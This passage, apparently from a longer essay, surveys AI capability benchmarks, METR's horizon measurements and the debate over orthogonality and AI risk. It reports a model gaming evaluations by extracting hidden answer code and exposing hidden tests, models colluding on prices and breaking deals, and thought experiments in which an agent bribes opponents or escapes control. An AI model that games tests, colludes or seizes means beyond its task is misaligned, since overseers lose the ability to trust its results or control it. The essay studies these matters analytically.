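ARC Prize prefers the Standard harness for comparing companies because it treats every model alike, and thinks a future AGI should be able to win with it. That is reasonable for a competition, but scores with the adapter better predict what Astra will bring about, since people who want results will use the adapter.

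The choice of harness can also reverse a ranking. ARC Prize scored Claude Opus 5 at 30.16 percent, about half of Astra's best Standard score. Strands Agents claims 99.95 percent for the same model in its own harness. If this is right, Opus 5 in a good harness outperforms Astra in a plain one. The company is promoting its product, but its claim fits what OpenAI found with an earlier model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, with the two settings now in the adapter, solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the official harness.

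So a score for acting measures a model and a harness together. The harness's effect on the score resembles the problem of choosing a baseline for optimization power, but is easier to handle because testers can state which harness they used.

ARC-AGI-3 also provides evidence about learning efficiency, which Chollet considers the core of intelligence. In the adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient. The comparison counts only experience within each game, not Astra's training. ARC Prize says that the games are far simpler than the real world, with fixed rules and definite endings, and that the result doesn't make Astra an AGI.

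### Longer and messier work

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a benchmark of the same name in which a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. The model manages stock, sets prices and negotiates with suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it. The benchmark resembles Lohhausen, the simulated town that German students governed, except that the goal is clear from the start. When the benchmark came out in late 2025, Gemini 3 Pro did better than Claude Sonnet 4.5, but Andon Labs, which developed the benchmark, calculated that a good strategy would earn about $63,000 a year, far more than any model earned.

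Andon Labs later had three models run competing machines. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. We can't compare this with the $63,000 because competition lowers prices. The models began to coordinate prices by email, but GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it.

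Simulations still have a score that a computer can calculate, unlike most work. METR says its own tasks are "cleaner" than real jobs and that models do worse on messier ones. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an update from November, reports how often AI agents complete real research tasks at the company by themselves. It gives success rates for tasks that would take a person two to four hours and four to eight hours. The last two columns below apply METR's formula to those rates, assuming typical task lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

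| Month in 2026 | 2–4 hour tasks | 4–8 hour tasks | Implied 50% horizon | Implied 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 23% | 13% | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October | 46% | 35% | 2 hours 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

By this rough calculation, the 50 percent horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than on METR's tasks, while the 80 percent horizon barely changed. The calculation fits a curve to only two success rates, but Naam used more detailed data and also finds slow growth at 80 percent. After adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, he puts the current 80 percent horizon at 16 minutes. His figure for Google is nine minutes.

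Naam concludes that METR's chart and the forecasts based on it are badly misleading about real work. He has a good point about reliability, but the horizons aren't directly comparable. METR's times are for people new to a project, and Naam mentions an estimate that experts in the field could be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates assume its own researchers, a two-hour task there might be a 20-hour task for METR. That would explain most of the gap between 2 hours 13 minutes and a working week. It wouldn't explain all of the gap at 80 percent, where Naam finds that the index predicts horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's, because dividing by ten still leaves a factor of three.

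Agents' success depends on the kind of task as well as its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but 35 percent of those that involved launching them and 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

### What counts as success?

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon but couldn't settle on an estimate, because the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it revealed the hidden tests by adding code to its interim submissions.

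| How METR treats runs with cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Leaving out the cheating removes all the data on several of the longest tasks, which is why the interval for the middle figure extends to more than five years of full-time work. Other evidence suggested to METR that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lowest figure would put Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6.

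The three figures differ because achievement is relative to a goal. A run that finds the hidden answer is a complete success if the goal is a high score, but may achieve nothing if the goal is working software. Yudkowsky's measure would give that run many bits if outcomes are ranked by score, and possibly none if they are ranked by how well the software works. The usual method, which counts every cheating run as a failure, is right for someone who wants to use the model as a programmer. But it leaves out a skill that matters to someone worried about what the model could bring about, since finding a way around the rules can itself be difficult.

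We also can't infer from such a run what the model wanted, or whether it wanted anything. METR points out that the wording of the instructions affects how often models cheat. To investigate this, researchers need to measure how strongly a system's behaviour is directed at a particular goal, separately from how capable it is.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) propose such a measure in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. They ask how much better we can predict a system's choices if we assume that it is pursuing a given goal, more or less reliably, than if we assume that it chooses at random. Suppose a mouse repeatedly chooses between two tunnels, one of which leads to cheese. If it always takes the right one, the assumption that it wants cheese saves us 1 bit per choice. If it takes the right one 80 percent of the time, the saving is

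0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.5) = 0.28 bits.

If it chooses at random, the saving is zero. This makes Yudkowsky's rule for when to assume a mind more precise, and it lets us test rival goals against the same behaviour. If a model takes shortcuts only when they raise its score, assuming that it wants a high score will predict its actions better than assuming that it wants working software.

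The measure doesn't fully separate trying from being able, though. A mouse with a poor sense of smell might want cheese just as much and still score only 0.28 bits. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues (2025) address this by testing a model on the parts of a task separately, predicting how well it would do on the whole task if it fully used those skills, and comparing the prediction with its actual performance. Suppose random choices would score 40, the model's skills would allow it to score 80, and it scores 60. It has covered half the distance from 40 to 80, so we could call it 50 percent goal-directed on this task.

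Most of the models tested fell short of what their skills allowed, and urging them to try harder made only a moderate difference. How goal-directed a model was stayed fairly consistent across tasks and differed from how well it performed. This suggests that even with a perfect test of a model's skills, we would not know how much it will achieve with them. The models are now old. The researchers also set all the goals, so the results don't show whether a model would pursue a goal nobody gave it.

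## Does the argument for AI risk use two meanings of intelligence?

Researchers have tested how fully models use their skills in pursuing goals that the researchers set. The argument for AI risk goes further, claiming that a very capable machine could escape human control and pursue a goal that harms us. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think the argument works only because "intelligence" changes its meaning halfway through. They reconstruct it like this:

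1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

Müller and Cannon accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" has a different sense in each. They say that premise 1 is about general intelligence, the full range of human mental abilities at a higher level, while premise 2, the orthogonality thesis, is about instrumental intelligence, the skill of finding means to a goal without questioning the goal. One could object that general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence. They reply that the orthogonality thesis would then hold for only part of what makes the machine superintelligent.

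Using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout the argument leads to a dilemma. Suppose the word means general intelligence in both premises. People can ask whether their goals are worth having, and they sometimes give them up. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to see it as a waste of a life. A machine with every human ability should be able to question its goals too, so it's no longer obvious that it could have just any goal.

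The argument could instead use "intelligence" in the instrumental sense in both premises. AlphaGo plays the board game Go better than any person but threatens nobody, because it has no information about anything beyond the board. To become dangerous, a Go machine would have to realise that it can't win if someone switches it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon list four such thoughts that the machine could have under the argument for risk, and ten that it apparently could not, such as that stabbing people hurts them and that some things matter more than winning at Go. They ask why a machine that can think of killing everyone should be unable to see that this would be bad.

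They accept that a powerful but unreflective machine could do great damage, and that they may have overlooked a sound argument for existential risk.

Their reconstruction also differs slightly from the argument its defenders need. A serious risk requires only a substantial chance that the machine escapes control, not a certainty. Premise 2 is only that harmful goals are possible, so defenders also need some reason to think that the machines people actually build might have them.

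### Can a machine take a wider view without questioning its goal?

A Go program is harmless because it models only the board and can only make moves. Suppose we keep its goal of winning but give it a model of the world that includes power cuts and bank accounts, and the means to act on them. It has a 60 percent chance of beating its opponent if the power stays on, and a 10 percent chance of forfeiting the game because of a power cut. If it starts playing immediately, its chance of winning is 0.9 × 0.6 = 54 percent. If it arranges a backup generator first, the chance is 60 percent. If it also bribes the opponent, the chance might be 95 percent.

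A program that picks the action with the highest estimated chance of winning will choose the generator and the bribe. Both are well outside the game, but the program can choose them without evaluating whether winning at Go is worthwhile. It acts on thoughts that change its estimate, so the line between Müller and Cannon's two lists isn't arbitrary. The program may take into account that stabbing people hurts them, because injured people call the police, but the pain itself doesn't affect the estimate.

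In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström says a thought is accessible to a machine, in one sense, if the machine can consider whether it is true. A superintelligence could consider anything that people can, so all 14 thoughts are accessible to it in this sense, but it wouldn't necessarily accept them. Greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to accept a false claim, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "negative utility" means winning fewer games of Go, and killing everyone wouldn't change the number of wins, the machine will correctly reject the claim that killing everyone has negative utility. If it means more suffering, the machine can accept the claim and still not care.

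Müller and Cannon's illustration also suggests that a wide view and a fixed goal are compatible. They compare instrumental intelligence to a foot soldier, who looks for ways to carry out orders, and general intelligence to a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is. The general may even decide to lose a battle in order to win the war, but she hasn't asked whether the war is worth winning.

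They also cite Legg and Hutter's definition as an example of instrumental intelligence, although it requires success in a wide range of environments. Instrumental intelligence therefore needn't be narrow. Chess programs are both instrumental and narrow, which makes the two properties easy to confuse.

In 2021, one could still fairly ask how a machine would work out what is relevant outside its game. Language models have made this easier to imagine, because their training text covers almost every subject. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's tasks, and whatever the reason, it could look beyond the intended task without first deciding whether a high score was worth having.

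### Does reflecting on a goal mean changing it?

Müller and Cannon consider four ways a generally intelligent machine might keep a bad goal. It might be unable to reflect on the goal, be able to reflect on it but never do so, reflect on it but never revise it, or revise it but not act on the revised goal. They reject all four because people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the revised goals.

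Häggström agrees that a superintelligence would be able to reflect, since people can, and that it would act on whatever goals it had, since that is what having a goal means. He leaves open how often it would reflect on its final goals, but he thinks it would rarely change them.

Suppose a machine built to maximise paperclips considers whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It would compare the two goals by the number of paperclips each produces, so, like the machine that builds titanium cubes, it has no reason to switch. Dung gives the example of someone who wants his football team to win. This person has a reason to keep his goal, because without it he might join the other side. Dung accepts that a superintelligence might know what morality requires and be able to reconsider its goals, but he denies that what it already wants would usually give it a reason to make those goals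 moral.

Häggström imagines one exception, in which a more powerful AI captures the paperclip maximiser and orders it to adopt ecosystem preservation as its goal. If the maximiser refuses, the captor will destroy it and every paperclip the captor finds. If it obeys, the captor will maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, as big as Sweden's highest mountain. The maximiser rewrites its own goal because obeying leads to more paperclips. A captor that loved staplers could have made the same threat, so the change isn't evidence about which goal is better.

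This reasoning depends on the machine having a definite final goal by which it judges everything else. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such a clever machine couldn't rise above its narrow view and see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström replied that if it did, its goal had never been simply to maximise paperclips, but must have been something like maximising paperclips until it found a worthier goal. This nearly makes his claim true by definition, and he admits that the reply is somewhat circular because it assumes that stable final goals are possible.

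Human examples don't settle whether reasoning can change a final goal. Someone raised to make paperclips may stop as an adult, but perhaps she only ever wanted her parents' approval and can now get it without paperclips. In that case, her final goal stayed the same. Having children or converting to a religion seems to change people's goals more deeply, though often more through experience and the people around them than through argument. Häggström suggests that people's goals are flexible partly because people are confused about what they want. If so, a machine trained on human text might be confused in the same way, and his argument would apply to it less well than to a paperclip maximiser.

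However, a machine with unsettled goals wouldn't necessarily drift towards good ones. Müller and Cannon describe an adult who lets a child win at chess, having realised that the point is for both of them to enjoy it. Another adult could reflect just as carefully and conclude that the child needs to learn how to lose. Two patriots from rival countries could both think hard about their loyalties and become more patriotic. People also use their reasoning to defend what they already believe, and in Stanovich and West's experiments the students with higher test scores did this about as much as the others. A machine could also change its mind too late to help us, if it first considers whether Go is important after it has turned the planet into computers.

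#### What would make a superintelligence moral?

Häggström says most of his argument would fail if three claims were all true: objective moral facts exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and any such agent that discovers them will act on them. Philosophers dispute all three. Someone who gave the first claim a 50 percent chance, and each later claim a 50 percent chance if the earlier ones were true, would put the chance of all three at 12.5 percent. That person would have reason to worry somewhat less about AI risk, but would still have reason to worry. Häggström puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next 100 years at around 10 percent.

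The requirement that moral knowledge leads to action is especially demanding. Some philosophers hold that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong is at least somewhat motivated to avoid it. Dung argues that people who expect this motivation to make a superintelligence moral misunderstand what the view implies. A motive can lose to a stronger one, as when someone who wants to keep to a diet breaks it.

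Even a perfectly moral machine might not be safe for us. Häggström uses Bostrom's example, in which the objectively right thing to do is to maximise pleasure. Human brains produce pleasure inefficiently, so the machine would have a strong moral reason to replace us with something better at it. Müller and Cannon accept that human extinction could be the best outcome. It would then, they say, be odd to call it a risk, though the people facing extinction might still call it one.

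Müller and Cannon also consider the possibility that no goal is better than any other, in which case a machine would have nothing to discover by reflecting on its goals. They say that people who take this view can't discuss whether human extinction would be bad. Häggström calls this a straw man, since he is sceptical of objective moral facts yet argues about ethics almost every day.

#### Armstrong's version of the thesis

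Armstrong avoids most of this dispute by asking only which agents could exist. His version of the orthogonality thesis in *General purpose intelligence* is that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, as long as the goal isn't unmanageably complex and doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence. By "intelligent" he means effective at achieving goals in general situations, however the agent works internally. This meaning is broad enough for premise 1 and doesn't require the agent to revise its goals, so we can use it in both premises.

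Armstrong's wording also shows how much the usual connotations affect our judgment of a claim. It sounds plausible that all rational beings would come to follow the same morality, but ridiculous that all "superefficient algorithms" would end up doing the same task.

One of his arguments uses an Oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. He connects it to an AI of human-level ability whose goal is to maximise paperclips. The weaker AI queries the Oracle about what each of its plans would lead to, then carries out the one that produces the most paperclips. Together they form a superintelligent paperclip maximiser. To deny that such a system is possible, we would have to say that at least one of the parts is impossible to build, or that the parts would stop working when connected.

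The argument is good evidence that skill at prediction can serve many goals. But the weaker AI has to work out which questions to ask, and keep its goal of making paperclips once it has the answers. Armstrong claims only to have made the thesis more likely, not to have proved it, for machines that people could build. He adds that real developers will aim for a narrow range of goals, so the thesis is useful to them mainly as a warning that high intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals.

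Armstrong also suggested to Häggström an intermediate possibility, that reflection might lead machines with many different initial goals to a small number of final ones, some much better for us than others. Developers would then have less choice over a machine's final goals than the orthogonality thesis suggests, but they could still try to start it close to a good final goal.

### Does any step of the argument need g?

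Neither of Müller and Cannon's two senses is g. What they call general intelligence is closer to the capacities that people share, and a single machine can't have a g. We can check whether the argument needs g by asking what would be missing from each step if psychologists had never found a general factor.

| Step | What it requires | Does it need g? |
|---|---|---|
| AI gets much better at improving AI | Skill at programming and research | No |
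| An AI escapes human control | Skills that matter in a conflict, such as planning, persuasion or hacking | No |
| It could have a harmful goal | Skill at finding means that doesn't determine ends | No |
| It probably does have one | Facts about how developers train it | No |
| People can predict when this will happen | Test scores that are informative about skills nobody has tested | Not human g, but a general factor among AI models would help |

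The argument would therefore be unaffected if Thomson was right and human g reflects only overlapping processes, and evidence for g doesn't support it. The last row is different because it concerns how AI models' abilities correlate, which is also in dispute when people ask whether a machine can be "smarter than humans".

### Is there a single scale of intelligence?

According to The New Atlantis, the futurist Kevin Kelly argues that intelligence has more than one dimension and that "smarter than humans" is therefore meaningless. If he is right, the idea of superintelligence makes no sense, and the question of what goals it would have doesn't arise.

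The blogger Scott Alexander defends the idea of a scale of intelligence in *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023). He says that concepts are "bundles of useful correlations". Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother because he would beat her at boxing, wrestling and lifting weights, not because he has more of some mysterious essence of strength. Alexander argues that "Einstein is more intelligent than a toddler" is true in the same way. He reports a correlation of 0.72 between verbal and mathematics scores on the SAT, the American university entrance test, which is only slightly lower than the correlation of 0.76 between the grip strength of people's two hands.

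Alexander concedes that the question of whether Einstein was smarter than Beethoven may have no answer. He claims only that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves AI, is a coherent idea, not that one will happen. He compares it to a box of steroids with a very tight lid. Anyone strong enough to open the box can use the steroids to become stronger still, even though strength isn't a single thing.

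His examples are less convincing for machines. He points out that humans beat cows at both sections of the SAT, but cows fail both because they can't read. People's abilities may correlate partly because nearly everyone has eyes, hands, language and a lasting memory, any of which a machine can lack. GPT-4 would do well in a written exam on the rules of football but can't kick a ball, while a trained monkey might be able to kick one but would fail the exam. It isn't very useful to ask which of them is better at football, or whether a chatbot is smarter than a self-driving car.

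Alexander's argument is stronger when the machines being compared are similar. He argues that adding computing power and training data tends to improve most of a model's skills together, and factor analyses of language models broadly support this. It makes sense to say that GPT-4 is more intelligent than GPT-2, even if the car has no obvious place on the same scale.

#### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject a single scale of intelligence, even as an approximation, in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They build on the philosopher Susan Schneider's criticism of the idea that AI will progress from narrow abilities to human-level intelligence and then to superintelligence. They expect AI to remain "strange", meaning that it will be far better than people at some tasks and worse at others, and will occasionally make mistakes that hardly any human would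 make.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, which is close to what this debate usually means by it. But there are countless possible goals and environments, and no neutral way to list and weight them, so two equally plausible formulas might give the same system very different scores. Legg and Hutter face the same difficulty in choosing a reference machine. Chilson and Schwitzgebel add that IQ tests don't solve it, because at best the scores correlate with a wider set of abilities in one species.

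They also warn against judging a system by a single failure. An image classifier that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle may still be very good at recognising objects, just as people who fall for optical illusions can still see. Schneider says superhuman AI might catch people off guard if they expect AI to become humanlike first.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that chess programs are narrower than people on almost any plausible measure, and that intelligence is more general when it covers more goals and environments. So their view rules out a precise ranking of all minds, but still allows some claims that one system is more capable than another.

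#### Better at two thousand things

Yudkowsky and Soares say that such claims are all they need. *Doesn't intelligence consist of multiple skills?*, a page on their book's website, concedes that it may be hard to say which of two siblings is smarter if one is better at composing music and the other at writing novels. But Yudkowsky and Soares think it's silly to insist that the two are equal if one is better at a single thing and the other at two thousand.

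If a machine is one point better than a person at each of 2,000 skills and one point worse at one other, the person has the higher weighted total only if that one skill has more than half of all the weight. If the machine is better at every skill, it has the higher total whatever the weights are. The arbitrariness that Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe matters most when each side has many strengths.

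But counting skills is of little use, because we can divide them up however we like. A pocket calculator beats people at millions of different sums, but nobody thinks it is dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares partly avoid this problem by saying that AI will eventually surpass people at skills of "immense practical importance". This claim matters more than the number of skills, and it needs evidence about particular ones, such as research and persuasion.

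Another page, *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, notes that humans have won 77 Nobel Prizes in Chemistry over the last 30 years and chimpanzees have won none. Yudkowsky and Soares use "intelligence" as a label for whatever abilities account for such differences. They admit that they have no precise definition, and that by some definitions a machine that outdid every scientist might not be "truly intelligent". Like Bostrom, they care about what effects such a machine would have rather than whether it should be called intelligent.

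Uneven abilities could still affect who wins a conflict. A machine that was better than people at 2,000 skills might have one weakness that people could exploit, if they found it in time. But people who had seen it make absurd mistakes might underestimate it. In either case, a total score would be a poor guide to the outcome.

#### Would correlated skills mean fewer warnings?

Sceptics of an "AI IQ" point out that AI's abilities have arrived in a surprising order. Models wrote good essays while they still miscounted the letters in a word, so a model that matches a person at one task may not have the other abilities we would expect in that person. The sceptics therefore think it is unsafe to expect, as some people do, that AI will do limited harm before it can do anything irreversible, which would give governments time to react.

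However, if AI's skills are largely separate, we may get more warnings. Suppose that taking over a country requires both hacking and persuasion, and that each skill will reach the necessary level in one of the next ten generations of models. If the two always improve together and are equally hard to acquire, they will reach that level in the same generation, and we will never see one without the other. If they are unrelated and each is equally likely to arrive in any of the ten generations, they will arrive together only one time in ten, and the average gap between them will be 3.3 generations.

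A strong general factor doesn't always remove the warning, though, because some tasks are harder than others. If models improve along a single scale, they should be able to break into a poorly defended company well before they can take over a country. Someone who knew the distance between those two tasks on the scale could estimate how much time was left. If hacking and persuasion are unrelated skills, a model's brilliance at hacking is little help in predicting when one will be able to persuade people.

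## What can human links between IQ and morality tell us about artificial minds?

People who expect advanced AI to be benevolent often argue that smarter beings tend to be kinder. They point to intelligent animals that help one another, to societies that have grown less cruel as they became better educated, and to game theory, in which even selfish players often do best by cooperating. Some conclude that the way to make AI safe is to make it smarter.

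Among humans, there is some link between higher IQ and moral behavior. Questionnaires such as the Defining Issues Test are poor evidence for it, because a good reader can do well on them without behaving any better than other people. Experiments on cooperation are more useful, because researchers can watch what people do when being nice means giving something up.

### Do smarter groups cooperate more?

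Most of these experiments use the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. These are a player's points in one version:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 48 | 12 |
| Player defects | 50 | 25 |

Defecting earns more whatever the partner does, but two cooperators get 48 points each and two defectors only 25. If the same people play many rounds, they can reward each other for cooperating and punish each other for defecting.

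The economist Garett Jones (2008), in *Are smarter groups more cooperative?*, combined 36 repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments run at American universities between 1959 and 2003. For every extra 100 points in a university's average SAT score, its students cooperated 5 to 8 percent more often. The result held up under several checks.

Jones compared universities, which differ in more than their students' intelligence. Commenters on the forum thread *Higher intelligence correlates with greater cooperation* suggested that the SAT might also reward conscientiousness, or that some universities might teach in a way that encourages cooperation. A former SAT tutor replied that even strong effort had barely raised his students' scores.

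Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019), in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, avoided much of this problem by sorting students within one university, Warwick. The students took a Raven's matrices test. Two days later, the higher and lower scorers played in separate sessions without knowing why the experimenters had split them up. Of about 100 students asked afterwards, only one or two guessed that it had to do with intelligence.

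The students played for 45 minutes, using the points in the table above. After each round, the game had a 75 percent chance of continuing. When it ended, everyone got a new partner. Both groups cooperated about equally often in the first few games, but by the end the higher scorers were cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time and the lower scorers about 40 percent.

Proto and colleagues also sorted other students by conscientiousness. The more conscientious groups cooperated less, apparently because they were more wary of a partner who might defect. Conscientiousness is therefore unlikely to explain Jones's result.

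### Cooperation as a means to an end

The higher scorers may have cooperated because they were kinder, or because they were better at earning points. To tell these explanations apart, we can use two simple strategies to work out when cooperating earns more points. A retaliator cooperates until the partner defects, and then defects for the rest of the game. A defector always defects. A game with a 75 percent chance of continuing after each round lasts four rounds on average, and one with a 50 percent chance lasts two.

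| Strategy and chance of continuing | Expected points against a retaliator | Expected points against a defector |
|---|---|---|
| Retaliator, 75% | 192 | 87 |
| Defector, 75% | 125 | 100 |
| Retaliator, 50% | 96 | 37 |
| Defector, 50% | 75 | 50 |

In the longer games, a retaliator earns 67 more points than a defector when the partner retaliates and 13 fewer when the partner always defects. Retaliating therefore earns more on average if at least 16 percent of the other players are retaliators. In the shorter games, the threshold is 38 percent.

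Proto and colleagues estimated which strategies the students used in their last five games. In the longer games, 44 percent of the lower scorers always defected, even though more than enough of their partners were willing to cooperate to make cooperating worthwhile. Fewer than 5 percent of the higher scorers always defected. In the shorter games, cooperation was low in both groups, apart from one unusual session of higher scorers. About 77 percent of the lower scorers always defected, which was their best choice with so few cooperators around. So whether the higher scorers cooperated depended on the circumstances.

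Much of the difference in the longer games arose because lower scorers were more likely to defect after a round in which both players had cooperated. This mistake gains 2 points at once but, against a player who retaliates, loses an average of 69 later. When Proto and colleagues used games in which breaking a successful arrangement brings no immediate gain, higher and lower scorers stuck to such arrangements about equally well.

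The students' explanations also suggest that the higher scorers were no kinder than the lower scorers. The two groups were about equally likely to say that they cooperated because it was the right thing to do or because it made them feel nice. The higher scorers were also at least as quick as the lower scorers to defect against a partner who had defected.

Groups that were higher in agreeableness, a personality trait that includes altruism and trust, cooperated about 10 percent more in the first round, before they could have learned that cooperating was profitable. The gap later shrank. Agreeableness seems to have made people more likely to start out cooperating, whereas intelligence helped them keep cooperating when it was profitable.

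If this is right, people with higher scores should cooperate less when a game has only one round and defecting always earns more. *Intelligent people defect more in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma game* reports this result. The experimenters had predicted it because they thought more intelligent people would better understand why defecting was the rational choice.

Self-interested planning explains other one-round experiments less well. In a study that Proto and colleagues cite, truck drivers played a game in which one person could send money to another, who could then send some back. Drivers with higher IQs sent more at the start. As second players, they returned more to generous partners and less to ungenerous ones. Returning money in a single round earns nothing, so self-interested planning can't explain this. Some clever people may value fairness more, or they may apply a rule that usually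 benefits them in ordinary life.

### What follows from two correlations?

The argument that a superintelligence would be kind needs a link between morality and the ability to steer outcomes. In the human studies, morality correlates with test scores, and in other studies, test scores correlate with the ability to steer outcomes. These findings don't establish the needed link, because two traits can each correlate with a third without correlating with each other.

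Imagine 20 people, half of whom have high IQs. Each person is either good or bad at getting what they want, and either kind or unkind:

| | Effective and kind | Effective but unkind | Ineffective but kind | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High IQ | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Low IQ | 0 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

Seven of the ten people with high IQs are effective, compared with three of the other ten, so IQ correlates with effectiveness at 0.4. Six of the ten with high IQs are kind, compared with four of the other ten, so IQ correlates with kindness at 0.2. But only three of the ten effective people are kind, compared with seven of the ten ineffective people, so effectiveness and kindness correlate at −0.4.

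We can work out how far apart the correlations can be in general. Let a be the correlation between g and steering ability, and b the correlation between g and some measure of morality. With everything in standard deviations,

steering = a × g + √(1 − a²) × u

morality = b × g + √(1 − b²) × v,

where u and v stand for everything about steering and morality that g doesn't predict. Multiplying the two equations and averaging over everyone, as in the one-factor model, gives

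correlation between steering and morality = ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) × (correlation between u and v).

Since the last correlation can be anything from −1 to 1, the result must lie within

ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

For a, we can use 0.43, the average correlation between intelligence and success at controlling simulated systems. There is no agreed value for b, so 0.25 is only an illustration. It is plausible because two studies that gave players intelligence tests found correlations of 0.10 and 0.31 between a pair's average test score and how often both cooperated.

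| a | b | Lowest possible | If u and v are unrelated | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.43 | 0.25 | −0.77 | 0.11 | 0.98 |
| 0.90 | 0.25 | −0.20 | 0.23 | 0.65 |
| 0.97 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.48 |

With the first pair of values, the two correlations tell us almost nothing about the third. Even if g correlated at 0.9 with steering ability, better steerers could still be less moral on average. A positive correlation is guaranteed only if ab is greater than the square root, which simplifies to

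a² + b² > 1.

If b is 0.25, a has to be at least 0.97, so IQ tests would have to measure steering ability almost perfectly.

#### Are the extremes realistic?

A defender of the inference can reply that these are extreme cases. The correlation would reach −0.77 only if, among people with the same g, morality fell in exact proportion to steering ability. If only g connects the two, the correlation is ab, or about 0.11, which is a reasonable guess for humans. About 53 of every 100 people who are better than average at steering would then also be more moral than average, compared with 50 if there were no connection.

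But the overall correlation falls to about zero if steering and morality correlate at just −0.12 among people with the same g, and below that it turns negative. This could happen if ruthless people get their way slightly more often than equally clever people with scruples. If helpful people get more help from others, the overall correlation could instead be well above 0.11. To find out, researchers would have to measure steering and morality in the same people, and they would then no longer need IQ to estimate the correlation.

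The guess of 0.11 doesn't carry over to machines, because all the numbers behind it describe people. Among AI models, b depends on what developers do. Suppose a company makes two copies of a model and trains one to be honest with customers and the other to deceive them. Both copies might solve matrix puzzles equally well. If companies mostly release honest versions of their best models, test scores and honesty will correlate strongly across the models on the market. That correlation would be real and welcome, but it would result from the companies' choices. We couldn't use it to predict how a model would behave if its developer chose differently or made a mistake in training.

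### Knowledge or planning?

The human correlation can still tell us something about artificial minds if we know what produces it. An IQ score combines several abilities, and what we should predict about machines depends on which of them produce the correlation.

If the link between IQ and morality comes from verbal knowledge or schooling, we should expect a language model to understand moral concepts, because it has read millions of arguments about right and wrong. It should be able to explain why an act is cruel and predict who will object to it. But the link would give us little reason to expect the model to act on this knowledge, since a confidence trickster also has to know what people consider trustworthy.

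If the link comes from planning, we should expect a machine that plans well for its own benefit to cooperate in games where that serves its goals and defect in others. The Warwick experiment mostly supports the planning explanation, since the test had no words and the higher scorers cooperated most in the games where cooperation benefited them.

The truck drivers' generosity hints at a third explanation, that people who reason well might also care more about fairness. This would be the most reassuring explanation if it applied to machines, but we can't tell from a correlation among people whether it would.

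### Reasoning models in economic games

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) of Carnegie Mellon University tested how language models play such games. They compared models that reason at length before answering with closely related models that answer directly. Their title comes from a 2012 study, which found that people who decided quickly were more likely to cooperate. Later studies of people have had mixed results.

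In one of the games, the public goods game, four players each have 100 points and can keep them or put them into a shared fund. The experimenters double the fund and divide it equally. A player who contributes gets back only 50 of the 100 points, but each of the other three also gets 50. The group gains 100 points and the contributor loses 50. The table gives the number of times out of 100 that each model cooperated in this game and in a prisoner's dilemma:

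| Models | Prisoner's dilemma, without reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma, with reasoning | Public goods, without reasoning | Public goods, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 95 | 16 | 96 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 96 | 3 | 100 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 3 | 0 | 23 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 | 96 | 99 | 93 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 0 | 64 | 0 |

The reasoning versions cooperated less in every model family. They were also less generous in the dictator game, in which one player decides how much of 100 points to give away. Giving can't benefit the giver, so this game is closer to a test of kindness. GPT-4o gave an average of 50 points and o1 gave 42. Qwen3 gave 50 without reasoning and 10 with it.

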